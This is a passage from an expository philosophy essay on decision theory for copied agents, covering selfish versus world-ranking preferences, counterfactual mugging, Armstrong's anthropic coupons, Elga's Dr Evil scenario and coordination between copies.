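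A sceptic in the discussion denied that possible worlds can trade, and applied this view to *counterfactual mugging*, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The sceptic said that once the coin has landed tails, you should keep the $100, because the game is over. Copy 1 has a better reason to pay than the person who sees tails, because copy 2 really exists and will receive the 3, but that reason applies only if copy 1 cares about copy 2.

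### Where selfish values come from

Dai returned to selfishness in a later post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, which borrows from AI design to ask how an agent could come to care more about itself than about others. Dai describes three designs:

- The agent values its own perceptions, so each copy cares about what that copy perceives.
- The agent ranks worlds, and its makers have built a detailed description of the agent into the ranking.
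- The agent ranks worlds but its ranking changes. It starts by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

An agent that values its own perceptions has a centred preference. An agent with a built-in description of itself has a selfish but worlds-only preference, such as Alice's preference that Alice get the prize. The agent whose concern narrows has a worlds-only ranking at every moment, but its ranking keeps changing.

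In the payment games, each of the narrowing agent's two copies cares about both as long as they have made all the same observations, so each pays even if it treats the other's choice as fixed. Once copy 1 reads its number, it stops caring about copy 2, which has read a different number, and refuses to pay.

Dai points out that neither the perceiving agent nor the narrowing agent is *reflectively consistent*, meaning that each would want to change its own design. For example, both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, although beforehand they would have wanted to be agents that pay. A comment on the post gives a simpler case. Somebody is about to copy an egoist and then offer one of the copies a choice between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that the copy will choose the 2, but an egoistic copy will take the 1. The egoist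 therefore has a selfish reason to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

The design with a built-in description avoids this problem, but Dai thinks it can't be how humans begin, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves. One commenter replied that an agent doesn't need a description, because it can point to itself. For example, a number stored in a computer's memory can refer to a position in a file on that computer, and the same number copied to another machine refers to different data. This explains how a baby can be selfish without knowing its name, and why copies come into conflict, since the copied pointer refers to a different person.

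An agent that noticed its concern narrowing could freeze its current values, which would give it a fixed ranking that includes a description of the agent. Dai thinks such an AI would do this, but a human might decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and try to undo it. Someone who rewound their values to before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't say whether people should freeze their values or rewind them. Either would satisfy the worlds-only view, but copy 1 would still refuse to pay copy 2 if it had frozen its values after reading its number.

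### Armstrong's coupons

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. The nationalists phrase their preferences identically but want different things. If we replaced "my country" with each country's name, they would no longer be identical.

Armstrong shows how such differences affect a bet in a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. If a fair coin lands tails, a machine creates two identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, in separate rooms. If it lands heads, the machine creates only one of them, choosing either with equal probability. Each agent it creates may buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong uses only the probabilities an outsider would give: 1/4 for each world with a single agent and 1/2 for the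 world with both. This avoids the dispute about what probability an agent should give to heads after waking.

| What Sleeping Beauty values | Expected value if every agent buys | Buys if the price is below |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' total winnings | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Their average winnings | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Her own winnings, "physically" selfish | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Her own winnings, "psychologically" selfish | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

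The two definitions of selfishness differ about the world that contains only Snow White. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty gives that world a value of 0 because she isn't in it, while a psychologically selfish one counts Snow White's loss as her own because they have the same mind. If both agents exist, Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself on either definition. So selfish copies may buy at the same prices as copies that care about the total or as copies that care about the average, depending on the definition. Armstrong concludes in a note that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents able to change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

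The gap between these prices can be enormous. In a puzzle Armstrong takes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher wonders whether he lives in a small universe or a vast one. Suppose the small one contains one such philosopher and the vast one contains a trillion trillion, and all of them bet alike. On Armstrong's theory, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds. One who cares about everyone's total winnings accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one that the universe is vast, because if it is, all trillion trillion philosophers win the bet.

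Copies that agree to maximise a total may still have to decide which total. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes five copies who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. They spend a year in comas, fed in proportion to their numbers, and on waking they must bet on which number they have before learning how heavy they are. To maximise their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will be right. If they weight each copy's winnings by her mass, and the copy with number 10 weighs more than twice as much as a copy with number 1, they should all bet on 10. Either aim gives all five the same ranking of worlds.

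Armstrong's justification for the prices depends on what the copies want. If they have common goals, and so rank worlds alike, an earlier agent could have committed them to the best policy, and he argues that it shouldn't matter if no earlier agent existed. He doesn't apply this reasoning to selfish copies, because their preferences differ even when they are the same agent at different times. To get selfish copies to cooperate, he needs a further principle, that agents who face the same possible linked decisions with the same utilities should decide alike. He accepts that a causal decision theorist might object, and suggests treating the principle as a deal that selfish agents would want everybody to follow.

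Armstrong's full theory also covers agents who aren't identical. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, and calls it *self-confirming* if both agents believing it would make it true. In the payment game, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because selfish copies who believe it will both pay. "We will choose differently" is not, because a copy who believed it would expect −2 from paying and 3 from refusing, so both would refuse. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility assuming the linking holds.

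Differences in values can break the link between agents. If some of Bostrom's philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, the altruists can't assume that the selfish ones will bet as they do, because the two groups would choose differently even if both believed they were linked. But two selfish philosophers can be linked even though each wants the winnings for himself and they therefore rank worlds differently. They reason alike because they have the same centred function V, and the link depends on that.

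Armstrong says that agents who gain unequally from cooperation have to negotiate how to divide the gains, but he doesn't specify a method. He imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. Someone who considers only what their own choice causes would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor would want all its descendants to have it. Similarly, the original agent, if it cared equally about both copies, would have wanted copy 1 to pay. But a selfish copy 1 that knows its number has nothing to gain from the brand.

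### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a villain on the moon is about to destroy the Earth when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has made a duplicate of him, Dup, who is in a replica of his battlestation and is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

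Elga argues that the reader of the message should give equal probability to being Dr Evil or his duplicate, Dup, and should therefore surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Not caring what happens to duplicates doesn't remove this risk, because Dup has the same thought and the reader may be Dup. Suppose the plan's success is worth 4 to Dr Evil, torture is worth −10, and surrender is worth 0 to either man. Refusing then has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.

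Elga supports the equal probabilities with a story about Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. On heads they wake only Al, and on tails they wake only the duplicate. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, and so should still give heads a probability of 0.1. He thinks that Al should also give heads 0.1 if both men wake and he then learns "either it landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate". If a is Al's probability of being Al before he learns this, his probability for heads afterwards is

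0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)],

which equals 0.1 only when a is 1/2.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, call this argument circular, because they think only someone who already accepted equal probabilities could justify Elga's claim about the case where one man wakes. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually involve confusing risk, where the probabilities are known, with uncertainty, where they aren't. Still, Dr Evil's choice doesn't require exactly even odds. With the values above, he should surrender if his probability of being Dup is more than 2/7.

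The threat works because Dr Evil's selfishness is centred. Suppose instead that he ranked worlds only by whether *Dr Evil's* plan succeeds and Dr Evil stays unharmed. He would then refuse to give in, however likely he thought it that he was Dup. Dup would refuse too, and accept torture, because he would have the same ranking and it gives no weight to Dup's pain. The coordination argument is right about these two men, since their common ranking makes them act together and defeats the threat. But their ranking differs from that of the original Dr Evil, who wanted to avoid being in pain himself, whichever man he was.

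Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his own conclusion. Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him, and arranging for each to be tortured if it surrendered. On reading the message, he would think he was probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could answer with thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr Evil with millions more. It would be odd for the fate of the Earth to depend on this "brain race". But unselfish people could face the same problem, since someone who wanted as little torture as possible would also have to count the brains on each side.

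### Worlds-only preferences that conflict

Copies whose preferences are only about worlds can want opposite things, as Alice and Bob could. If copy 1 ranks worlds by copy 1's payoff and copy 2 ranks them by copy 2's payoff, copy 1 still refuses to pay.

The defender of the worlds-only view can reply that these copies no longer have the same preferences. The coordination argument concerns an agent that keeps its preferences when someone copies it. If the agent had a ranking U before, both copies have U afterwards, and learning their numbers won't make them disagree about which worlds are better. Copies with a selfish V might disagree about that once they learn their numbers.

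This is a good reply, but a shared U need not benefit everyone who holds it, as the chain of moments showed. If both copies can pay but care only about copy 1's payoff, only copy 2 will pay, so copy 1 gets 3 and copy 2 gets −2, for a total of 1. Two selfish copies whose choices are linked get 1 each, for a total of 2.

### Pressing the same button

Two copies can rank worlds the same way and still fail to coordinate. Suppose each is in a room with a red button and a green one, and they win a prize only if they press the same colour, but don't care which. Exact duplicates in identical rooms might match automatically, but copies that have spent a day apart might not. If each presses red with probability r, independently of the other, they match with probability r² + (1 − r)². When r is 1/2, they match only half the time.

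In Armstrong's terms, the linkings "we will both press red" and "we will both press green" are both self-confirming. The copies have to settle on one, and their ranking gives no reason to choose one over the other.

The defender can answer that a common ranking was meant to be necessary for coordination, not sufficient, and that these copies lack information about each other. If they had agreed on red before they separated, each would now have a reason to press red and no reason not to. In the one-sided payment game, by contrast, Copy 1 has a reason to break its agreement once it knows its number. Even agents with a common ranking and full information about the situation don't have to act alike. Perry's two hikers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, might both want John to survive, but only David can improve John's chances by running for help.

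The reply explains the failure, but the button game doesn't favour worlds-only preferences either. Two selfish copies who will each receive a prize if their choices match are in the same position as two altruists, since neither can win unless the other does. If "necessary" means that copies always need a worlds-only ranking to cooperate, selfish copies that pay because their choices are linked are a counterexample. A defender of worlds-only preferences can still make the weaker claim that a common ranking removes conflicts of interest in every game, whereas selfish copies avoid them only in some.

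### Is a useful preference the right one?

If the defender is right that copies with a common ranking of worlds usually do better, that would show that such a ranking is useful, which may not be a reason to think that preferences are properly about worlds. If someone offered Alice $1,000 to prefer tea to coffee, she would have a good reason to acquire the preference, but the offer wouldn't make tea taste better. Similarly, Dr Evil would be harder to threaten if he stopped minding pain, but that doesn't make it a mistake to mind it.

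Before the copies learn their numbers, a selfish copy can expect to gain 0.5 if both come to value the total. This gives it a reason to adopt the worlds-only ranking, but that reason comes from a centred preference. Once copy 1 knows its number, it would lose 2 from the change, so by its own standards it no longer has that reason.

The defender can reply that preferences are unlike tastes in drinks. In decision theory, a preference is whatever combines with beliefs to guide choices, so we can ask which kind of preference does this well. Lewis himself identified desires by the role they play. The defender can add that copies lose no practical benefit by giving up selfishness. If each copy knows its own needs best, the best policy under a common ranking can be for each to look after itself, and the copies can drop that policy whenever paying would do more good.

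This reply is strongest when someone is designing an agent and can choose its preferences before any copies exist. It is weaker for an agent that already has selfish preferences. Lewis was interested in how desires explain what people actually do, and a selfish copy 1 does refuse. To call that refusal a mistake, the defender needs to explain why copy 1, which cares only about itself, should judge its preferences by how well they serve both copies.
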